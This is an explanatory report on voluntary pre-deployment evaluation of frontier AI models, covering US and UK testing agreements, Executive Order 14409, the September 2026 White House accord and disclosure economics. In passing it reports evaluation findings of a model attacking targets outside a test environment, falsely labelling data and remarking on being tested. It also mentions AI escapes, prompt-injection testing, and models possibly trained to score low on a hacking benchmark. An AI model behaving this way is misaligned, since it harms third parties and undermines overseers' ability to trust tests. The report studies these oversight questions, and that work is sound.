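# Enforcement and accountability in voluntary evaluations of AI models

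## What is a voluntary evaluation regime?

In a voluntary evaluation regime, someone other than the developer tests an AI model with the developer's consent, and the developer has no legal duty to take part. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model. The evaluator may be a government body, a non-profit or a private firm. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, the most capable ones of their day, and much of it goes into pre-deployment evaluation, which is testing before the public can use the model. Evaluators look for abilities that could help an attacker break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and for conduct the developer did not intend, such as deceiving users. In the autumn of 2026, no law required developers to submit models to outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The European Union's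 AI Act recommends that large developers do this but does not require it.

### From agreement to release

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 but withheld it from most of its customers. Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reported that the company had briefed the US government beforehand on its plans and the models' capabilities, and had limited the launch "at their request". Only about 20 government-approved partners got Sol, the strongest of the family's three models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). A voluntary regime has five steps: an agreement, access, testing, a report and a decision on release. Who has the right to refuse differs from step to step.

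On 29 August 2024 (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI and Government Collaboration*), OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department's testing unit (the US centre). Either side could have declined to sign. Both companies had renegotiated their terms by May 2026. In June 2026, President Trump added a second route by executive order, under which developers may offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days of review before trusted partners receive them. Developers may decline this review too.

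The developer has most control over access. It chooses which version of the model to hand over, which safeguards are on, and how long the evaluator has. Developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They do this because an evaluator who meets only refusals learns how well the model refuses but little about what it could do if someone bypassed them. If the terms are poor, the evaluator can withdraw or do less. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then received only four. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary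 standard, AEF-1, which puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more, NPR noted.

The evaluator normally designs the tests. The US centre's tests cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and specialists from other agencies may take part, sometimes in classified settings. There is no public report of which of these tests the centre ran on GPT-5.6. White House officials had told the centre that same month to stop publishing its assessments while its internal work continued, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

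Developers also keep changing a model while others test it. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in the model's protections against cyber misuse, but the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could not test the final configuration to confirm this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. OpenAI did say that other outside testers had checked the final version, so the complaint is only about the lack of confirmation from UK AISI. That still matters, because a good result on one version of a model is weak evidence about a later version.

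Results can go to the developer, officials, the public or some mixture of these. They usually reach the public through the system card, a safety report that the developer writes and publishes alongside the model. Some evaluators also publish on their own sites, and the two versions may differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the security firm Irregular's scores and notes that no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that limit, but adds the firm's overall judgement, which the card omits, that offensive use "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". OpenAI chose which of Irregular's statements to include in its card, but it hid nothing important here, since the card rates Astra's cyber capability as Critical, the company's highest level.

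In a voluntary regime, the developer decides whether to release a model. For Astra, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient; no outside evaluator had a vote. OpenAI had less freedom in practice with GPT-5.6. Citing reporting by The Information, Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, says that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration approved customers one by one. Kundu calls the government's message a directive, while OpenAI called it a request. The review scheme was voluntary, so OpenAI could formally have launched anyway. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, regarded compliance as the most effective path to wider availability within weeks, and OpenAI had obvious reasons to think so because it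 would soon bring another model to the same officials.

### Who does the testing

The US centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Its advantage over private groups is that it is part of the government and can draw on security agencies and secret information that they cannot use.

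UK AISI covers a wider range. For Astra, it built a simulated hacking exercise in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident, and tested whether the model would attack targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. UK AISI also examined whether Astra's written reasoning would let a human supervisor notice misconduct, but did not have time to finish that part.

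The research groups include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), SecureBio and Apollo Research. METR is a non-profit best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete unaided. SecureBio runs biological tests. Apollo looks for strategic deception and sabotage. In one of its scenarios, Astra put false labels on data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned against giving the improvement much weight, because it had three days for the work and Astra's reasoning often contained remarks about being in a test.

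Commercial testers mostly work on security. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan hides hostile instructions in the files and web pages that a model reads, to test whether the model follows them. OpenAI reported that these attacks, with 15 attempts per scenario, had an estimated success rate of 8.5% on Astra and 27.0% on Sol.

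### Testing a model and auditing a company

Unlike the tests above, which examine a model, an audit of safety practices examines the people and procedures around it, so it needs different evidence. OpenAI says it encrypts stored copies of Astra and monitors the model's internal use with a system that alerts staff who can halt the work. An evaluator cannot confirm any of this by sending questions to Astra. An auditor would have to read logs, interview staff and check what happened the last time an alert went off, but even a clean audit would not show whether the next model can write a working exploit.

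Tests of safeguards fall somewhere in between. When SecureBio gave the protected version of Astra a set of requests it should refuse, the model refused 82.9% of them. That result applies to the product as it was configured during the test, and the company can change the configuration.

Audits of companies are newer. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. NPR described the arrangement as the first of its kind. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms under a separate business relationship.

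### What "binding" can mean

People who ask whether these regimes are binding may mean any of three duties. The first is a duty to take part, which requires a developer to let somebody test the model. The second is a duty to disclose the results to officials or the public. The third is a duty to act on the results by fixing the fault, restricting the model or not releasing it. A regime can impose one of these duties without the others. For example, if a law made developers publish test results but did not make them test, a developer with an untested model would have nothing to publish. If testing were compulsory but the results were secret, only ministers would learn them. A duty to act also needs a threshold set in advance, because otherwise the parties will argue about whether the result was bad enough.

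By this measure GPT-5.6 is an odd case, because OpenAI acted on the government's concerns even though the scheme did not require it to take part. The rules have also been hard to inspect, because the White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

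ABC News contrasts AI evaluation with car safety testing. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. It can buy cars from dealers, so it hardly needs the manufacturer's consent. An evaluator can't buy an unreleased AI model, so before release it depends entirely on the developer. Once the model is on sale, the evaluator can test it through its ordinary inputs and outputs, as any customer could (black-box access).

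Enforcement also differs from accountability. Enforcement means penalising a party for breaking a commitment, for example through a fine or the loss of a contract. Accountability is broader. A party is accountable when it has to explain its conduct to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. SecureBio's published note about its four days doesn't enforce anything, but it gives customers, journalists and legislators a precise question to put to OpenAI. If OpenAI has to answer one of them, that is a modest form of accountability. Evaluators can be accountable too. In August 2026 members of Congress, which controls the US centre's funding, began asking why the centre had stopped publishing.

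### How the arrangements grew up

The first general promise came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that included outside testing before release. That November, governments and leading developers met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed in principle that governments should help test the next generation of models. Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the time of the summit. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

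Unlike these promises to the world at large, the agreements of August 2024 were narrower and more practical, since each was between one company and one government office. On 5 May 2026 the US centre announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five, and said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, noted reports from a day earlier that the administration was considering mandatory review before release. The order that Trump signed in June kept review voluntary.

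The latest addition is the accord of 29 September 2026, which followed a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their makers' control. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The list of signatories includes Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the five companies in the May agreements, and omits Microsoft, which was. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, and without monitoring, violations may go undetected.

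### What an evaluation could achieve

An evaluation might act as a reputational signal, meaning information that changes what customers, investors or the public believe about a developer and so how they treat it. For that, the result has to reach them, and it has to have been possible for the developer to do badly. Some of the US centre's first 40 evaluations covered models that were still unreleased in May 2026, and any findings the centre kept private could not help customers choose between products.

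An evaluation might also inform the developer, which requires no publicity. In July 2025, specialists at the US centre searched for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI described the work as part of a joint effort to find and fix such flaws. A company that wants a safe product has good reason to welcome this kind of testing, but an indifferent company can ignore the findings.

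Governments also want the results for their own purposes. NIST says its agreements are meant partly to give officials a clear understanding of AI capabilities. In the case of GPT-5.6, the administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before hostile users had the model. The episode suggests that officials can use what they learn to put pressure on a launch, even where no statute provides for it.

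Finally, an evaluation can leave a record that is useful in enforcing the law. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructs regulators to explore the use of evaluations in applying existing law to AI systems, according to Tom's Hardware. Developers' statements about their tests may matter as much as the tests themselves. For example, OpenAI stated that the final version of GPT-5.5 blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's refusals). This is a specific factual claim about a product on sale, and anyone who obtained the test logs could check it.

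## What do the agreements and pledges oblige anyone to do?

None of the published texts legally requires a developer to give a model to an outside evaluator. Some contain promises, which vary in how much they demand of a company. The most demanding is the pledge companies made in Seoul in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks within limits that each company sets for itself. The public knows least about the agreements under which government testers receive models, because almost none of their terms have been published.

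The table compares the instruments on five questions. "Not public" means nobody has released the text that would answer the question. Entries also include any partial answers from official announcements or press reports.

| Instrument | Must the developer take part? | What access must it give? | Who may publish? | Must anyone act on a bad result? | How does a party leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
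| White House commitments, July 2023 | Signatories promise internal and external testing of major new models; no legal duty | None specified | The developer, which promises a public report | No | No exit terms; the promises last until similar regulation takes effect |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signatories promise risk assessments; outside testing only "as appropriate" | None specified | The developer, which promises a public safety framework | Yes, if risks pass limits that the developer has set | No exit terms |
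| US centre's agreements, August 2024 | Not public | Not public; officials announced access to major new models before and after release | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| US centre's agreements, May 2026 | Not public | Not public; officials describe testing before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Not public | Not public; officials mention "voluntary product improvements" | Not public |
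| UK memoranda with developers | Voluntary | Testing terms not public | Testing terms not public | Testing terms not public | Testing terms not public |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No | If the developer opts in, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No rule on publication | No | The developer need not offer the model |
| Framework of August 2026 | No | Not public | Not public; neither side reportedly has to publish | Not public | Not public |
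| White House accord, September 2026 | Signatories promise an outside assessment; no legal duty | None specified | No rule on publication | Companies promise to fix problems; no outside penalty | No exit terms |

### The public pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. In the one on testing, they promised internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. The companies agreed to draw on independent experts for this, but the commitments gave no government body or named evaluator the right to see a model. A company could claim to have kept this promise by hiring two biologists on a short contract. The companies also agreed to publish reports on new models, including the safety evaluations they had run but leaving out details that would be dangerous to release. They made no promise about what they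 would do if a test went badly.

The promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which the commitments illustrate with models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It is unclear whether that threshold stays at its mid-2023 level or rises with each new release. A fixed threshold would cover almost every large model released since then, while a rising one would exempt the newest model of a company slightly behind its rivals. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and nobody has settled whether the EU's AI Act or the newer state laws count as such regulations.

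Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments include a duty to act when a model reaches a risk threshold. Each signatory agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to set out what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. However, the company chooses the thresholds, assesses the model and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough.

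Under the Seoul text, companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate" and explain publicly how outsiders take part in assessing risk, "if at all". So a company could keep every Seoul promise without showing its model to any outsider, as long as it said so. A company that withholds details from the public should share them with trusted parties such as its home government, but again only as appropriate. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 text appoints anyone to check compliance or sets a penalty for a breach.

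### The testing agreements with governments

Outsiders know about the US centre's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic only from announcements. Officials said that the centre would receive major new models before and after their release, that the parties would research risks together, and that the centre planned to send the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. This leaves open whether a company had to hand over every major model, and who decided which models were major.

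NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements explains their purpose more fully than their terms. The renegotiated older agreements reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. Evaluators from other agencies regularly give feedback through a group of specialists, the TRAINS Taskforce, so other departments are likely to learn about the model of any developer that deals with the centre. The only response to bad results that the announcement mentions is "voluntary product improvements". This suggests a company could be told of serious faults and fix none of them, though the unpublished agreements may contain more.

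The public record doesn't settle whether the US agreements are contracts, though some press reports state that they "are not contracts". A contract generally needs an exchange of promises that both sides intend to be legally binding, whatever the document is called. The 2024 documents were memoranda of understanding, a form that officials often choose when they want to avoid binding themselves, which gives the press claim some support. NIST calls the 2026 documents "agreements". NIST and the developers could have used a binding form, since NIST has used firmer arrangements elsewhere. Organisations that joined the AI Safety Institute's research consortium had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of agreement that federal law specifically provides for. Without the text of the US agreements, one can say only that no binding duty on the developers is visible.

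One part of an agreement can also be binding when the rest is not. The strictest duties in these arrangements may well fall on the evaluator. A company that lends an evaluator a model with its safeguards removed would want enforceable promises of secrecy in return, and federal officials who leak trade secrets already risk prosecution under a separate statute.

Britain has published more, but much of it concerns subjects other than model testing. The government's memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025) are statements of shared intent covering public services and economic growth as well as security. They refer to cooperation with UK AISI but do not specify how long it gets with a model, which version it receives or when it may publish. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced a research memorandum with UK AISI, under which the company would share models, data and ideas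 with the institute and the two would publish some findings jointly. The memorandum does not disclose the terms for testing a particular model before release.

Cases like GPT-5.5, where UK AISI could not test the final configuration of the model's safeguards, are hard to interpret because the public doesn't know whether UK AISI had a right to test it. OpenAI broke no promise if UK AISI had no such right, but if it did and time ran out, the agreement failed when it was needed.

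### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mostly with defending government computer networks. Only section 3 concerns the review of new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, 60 days to create a test and a voluntary framework around it, in consultation with other offices.

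The test is a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, among others. A month earlier, NIST had described the US centre as the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. Under the order, NIST's director has a consulting role in designing the process but is not among the people the NSA must consult about a particular model.

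In outline, a developer that opts in would first ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would then choose those partners together, aiming to give early access to organisations that protect critical infrastructure. General release would normally come later, and the order gives no date for it.

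It is reasonable to keep the benchmark classified, because a company that knew the tasks could train its model to score low on them and avoid the designation, and a hostile government could learn which weaknesses most worry American officials. But the secrecy also prevents developers from working out whether their models will qualify, and outsiders from checking whether officials apply the same threshold to every company. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but aren't required to.

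The threshold depends on hacking ability alone. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but wrote poor attack code would fall outside the definition, even though the US centre tests for biological risks under its own agreements.

The 30 days are a maximum, and there is no minimum, so a developer that gave access to its model for only a weekend would comply. The full 30 days would be just enough to satisfy the AEF-1 standard, which calls for 20 business days, or about four weeks. The order sets no pass mark and lists no steps to follow if a test goes badly. Its firmest provisions on handling models protect the developer by subjecting the government's access to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

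Section 3(c) addresses the fear that review would become a requirement to get permission. Nobody may read section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and Congress can still create a licence. The clause also does not prevent informal pressure of the kind OpenAI faced over GPT-5.6, about five weeks before the framework existed.

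Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, its staff or "any other person". A customer or competitor therefore can't use the order to sue a developer that skipped the review. A developer also can't use it to sue the government if officials keep a model for longer than 30 days, although its confidentiality agreement with the government might give it a separate claim.

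Supporters of this design can argue that companies hand over unprotected models more readily when they are free to refuse, and that a compulsory scheme might spend its first years in litigation. These are good reasons to let developers choose whether to take part, but they don't justify hiding the terms of participation.

### The framework of August 2026

The administration met its deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to brief companies the following day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. This is odd, because the order directed officials to design the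 framework "with AI developers". The companies may have contributed ideas earlier without seeing the result.

The framework was still confidential in September. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the developer had to publish results or say whether a model had gone through the review. Buyers of a new model may therefore have no way to know whether officials reviewed it or what they found.

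On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the document, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The signatories include both the progressive Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions for national security, but argued that it had to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that if only the largest companies know the rules, smaller developers and those that release their models openly are at a disadvantage, and the largest firms may gain influence over the regulator. Semafor had noted in August that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read.

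The letter's case for partial disclosure is strong because the executive order shows that the government can publicly describe the steps of a review without revealing the test questions. A published framework could state who receives the results and how a developer can appeal a designation, while the benchmark tasks stay secret. The White House would not tell Semafor whether it planned to release the framework.

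On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the document and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to UK AISI, which depends on American companies for most of the models it tests. A complete ban seems unlikely, because UK AISI examined GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a month after officials finished the framework. Conner's headline calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, which describes what happened to GPT-5.6 better than it describes the text of the order. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the GPT-5.6 case or the order is the better guide to how officials now treat new models.

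The same month, the Federation of American Scientists objected to accepting AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence" in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which discusses how to strengthen the order. There were no reports of the framework's release by early December.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump posted the text publicly on Truth Social, his social network. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the title is Trump's preferred name for AI.

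The signatories agreed to four layers of control, the lowest of which is technical controls inside the company. Developers are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models (whether the models behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also to make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Taken literally, this promise is demanding because a single escape by a model would break it, but it doesn't define how much monitoring is enough.

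The layer above these controls is an internal team, which checks that they work and that somebody fixes any problems. The next layer is the outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls. The top layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone below and must ensure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

This is closer to an audit of a company than to a test of a model, and the wording limits what the audit can find. The outsider assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides how those controls are meant to operate. Suppose a developer's monitoring system is designed to check one in every thousand of its agents' sessions for signs of hacking. If the system reliably does this, an auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended, even though it misses nearly all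 of the hacking. An auditor with a broader assignment might call the system inadequate, but the accord does not require companies to give auditors that assignment.

The accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. In practice, each company can therefore pick its own auditor and agree on the method with it. The companies are also to meet regularly to establish best practices and the standards they will have to meet. This might work tolerably well at first, because few people outside the companies know how to monitor thousands of AI agents, but it also gives six competitors a shared interest in a standard that all of them can easily pass.

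An audit that finds a problem has consequences only inside the company. The board committee must make sure the company fixes the problem, but it has no deadline and no duty to hold back a release in the meantime. The auditor does not have to tell the government or the public. If the directors decide that a fault is tolerable, the accord gives nobody outside the company a way to overrule them. The headline of the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) accurately describes this arrangement as self-policing.

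On 3 December officials met the signatories and set some dates, according to a White House statement relayed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. The auditor's task seems broader here than in the accord, but a press summary is weak evidence of what the auditors' contracts will contain. The companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and are to "aim" to have their board committees meet by that day to review compliance.

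The dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, since one without an auditor on 1 January has clearly missed a deadline. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start work with little to audit against. The company's own directors will review its compliance with the accord, and the statement mentions no penalty for missing a date.

The signatories said they were committed to the controls whether or not anyone required them, and wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. They included no procedure for leaving, so a company could dismiss its auditor without giving notice or reasons. Since the company never had to publish the audits, customers might not notice that the audits had stopped.

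## When does a voluntary evaluation tell outsiders anything?

Customers, investors and legislators see little of the exchanges between developers and evaluators. They may know that a company signed the White House accord, or notice that a system card leaves out a result they expected. They can learn from such facts only if a developer with a dangerous model would have acted differently. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants, shopkeepers and company managers, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI developers.

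### Taking part as a signal

Outsiders might learn something from a developer's decision to agree to a test. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied a similar problem for employers, who cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them. He argued that productive applicants can set themselves apart by acquiring something costly, such as a degree, but only if it costs more for applicants who are less productive. If the cost is the same for everyone, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

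In Spence's example, workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement therefore raises a worker's pay by 1, which is more than the education costs the first group if y* is below 1, and more than it costs the second group if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups, because only the more productive workers gain by meeting it, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. A requirement of 0.5 would not separate them, because both groups would meet it.

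The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluation. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gains 10 in extra sales by announcing that outsiders tested its model, and that preparing the model for them costs 2. If the results stay private and the developer can ignore them, careless and careful developers alike gain 8 from taking part. Now suppose that the evaluator publishes the results and that failing costs the developer 20. A careful developer whose model fails one time in ten can expect to lose 2 from failures, so it still gains 6 overall. A careless developer whose model fails six times in ten can expect to lose 12, which would leave it 4 worse off, so it stays away. But if the test is so easy that the careless developer fails only two times in ten, it gains 4 and takes part. Outsiders can therefore learn something from a developer's decision to take part only if failing costs it money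 and the test is hard enough to keep careless developers away.

Spence also noted that the cost of a signal may vary with one kind of ability and not with another. Supporting outside testers is a small expense for Google but could be a large one for a careful start-up. If so, taking part is better evidence of a company's size than of its safety. No published term of the US centre's testing agreements makes taking part more expensive for a developer with an unsafe model, so a signature alone is weak evidence of safety.

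### Why silence should count as bad news

Once a developer has a result, it must decide whether to publish it. In theory, outsiders can make it publish by assuming the worst if it doesn't. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples later. If the seller gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Similarly, if the seller promises at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six.

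Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, illustrates the argument step by step. Students' grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and each student chooses whether to reveal theirs. If only students above 3.8 do so, the rest average 2.9, and everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, so the next group reveals theirs too. This continues until only the student at the bottom has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling.

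Grossman showed that unravelling does not depend on competition or reputation, since it occurs even when the seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell that something is missing, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

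For several reasons, customers don't reliably assume the worst about results that an AI developer withholds. If they did, they would treat a developer that kept quiet about a biological test as if its model had done as badly as possible. If a developer said only that its model was below the company's highest risk level, they would assume it was just below. Nobody would then need a law requiring developers to publish results.

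Unravelling requires claims that a third party can check. Grossman contrasted the number of oranges in a box with a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy". Irregular's count of the security challenges that GPT-6 Astra solved is like the number of oranges, while a company's statement that its safeguards are sufficient is closer to the promise. Even the count's reliability depends on the evaluator's honesty, which is harder to assume when the developer pays the evaluator.

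Buyers and sellers also have to agree on which results are good. Grossman could rank his products by what customers would pay for them. A hacking score is harder to rank, because a security firm may pay more for a model that finds many flaws, while a legislator may find the same score alarming. A developer that withholds such a score could be hiding a dangerous model or a mediocre one. Tests of safeguards don't have this problem, since few legitimate customers want a model that complies with more requests for help with weapons.

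Finally, publishing a detailed report takes work and can help attackers or rivals. Smith's lecture includes a model by the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia in which a firm pays a fixed cost, c, to disclose its quality. The firm discloses only if its quality is above a threshold T, where T − c equals the average quality of the firms below T. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore leaves the worst fifth of results undisclosed, even though everyone knows that the results exist.

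### When outsiders don't know that a result exists

Silence is also hard to interpret when the developer may have nothing to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't harm their firms' future earnings. In the model that Smith's lecture attributes to him, investors don't know whether the manager has any information. A manager who has none can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

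To apply this to AI, suppose that a model's safety is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. An evaluation has produced a result with probability p, and any result reveals the model's safety exactly. The developer can publish or withhold a result but can't falsify it, and outsiders value a model at its expected safety. The developer will publish any result above some threshold, x.

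Silent developers are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all developers have no result, and their models average 0.5. Another share, p·x, have a result below the threshold, and their models average x/2. Outsiders therefore value a silent developer's model at

[(1 − p)/2 + p·x²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x].

A developer whose result is exactly x must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet. Setting the expression equal to x and rearranging gives

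(p/2)x² + (1 − p)x − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

The solution is x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). The table shows what follows for four values of p.

| Chance that a result exists (p) | Developers publish results above (x) | Share of all developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
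| 1 | 0 | 0% | – |

When evaluations are rare, a developer can hide almost any below-average result, and outsiders lower their estimate of its model only from 0.50 to 0.49. When nine models in ten have results, silence lowers the estimate much more, and developers hide only results below 0.24. When every model has results (p = 1), no developer can pass its model off as untested, and unravelling is complete.

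Smith proves that the threshold is below the average for every value of p. Developers therefore publish every above-average result they have, and the published results make the models look better than they are. At p = 0.5, the published results average about 0.71, while the models average 0.5.

As a new evaluation regime grows, developers may hide more bad results, even though outsiders have more reason to suspect any developer that stays silent. The share of all developers hiding a bad result is p·x, which rises from 5% at p = 0.1 to 25% at p = 0.75 and is still 22% at p = 0.9.

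### Making participation public

A developer's choice depends on outsiders' estimate of p, the probability that it has a test result. An evaluator can raise that estimate for tested models by announcing which ones it has tested, without publishing any scores. Suppose that evaluators have tested half of all models, outsiders don't know which, and one of the tested models has a safety of 0.3. Its developer keeps quiet, and outsiders value the model at 0.41. If the evaluator then publishes a list of the models it tested, outsiders know that this developer has a result. They would now assume the worst if it stayed silent, so the developer does better to publish and have its model valued at 0.3. Developers of untested models gain from the list, because outsiders now value their models at 0.50 instead of 0.41.

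Because of this last effect, a developer that suspects its model is unsafe has a reason to stay off the list. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, analysed sellers who choose whether to test their products, and found that they test and disclose the results unless disclosure is mandatory. Under voluntary disclosure, a seller that has not tested can't prove it, and buyers suspect that it is hiding a failure, so it may as well test and publish. Under mandatory disclosure, buyers can infer that a silent seller that obeys the law has not tested. A public list of tested models could have a similar effect by making it easy for a developer to prove that it has not tested its model. A list therefore works best if customers also ask why a model is missing from it.

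The list would also need to name the tests. Milgrom's salesman holds many pieces of data, and the buyer's scepticism works only if the buyer can tell that one is missing. A reader who knows that Apollo Research tested Astra still doesn't know how many scenarios it ran, so for any one scenario p may still be well below 1. Evaluators that publish on their own sites, as Irregular did, reduce this problem because the developer no longer decides alone what is published.

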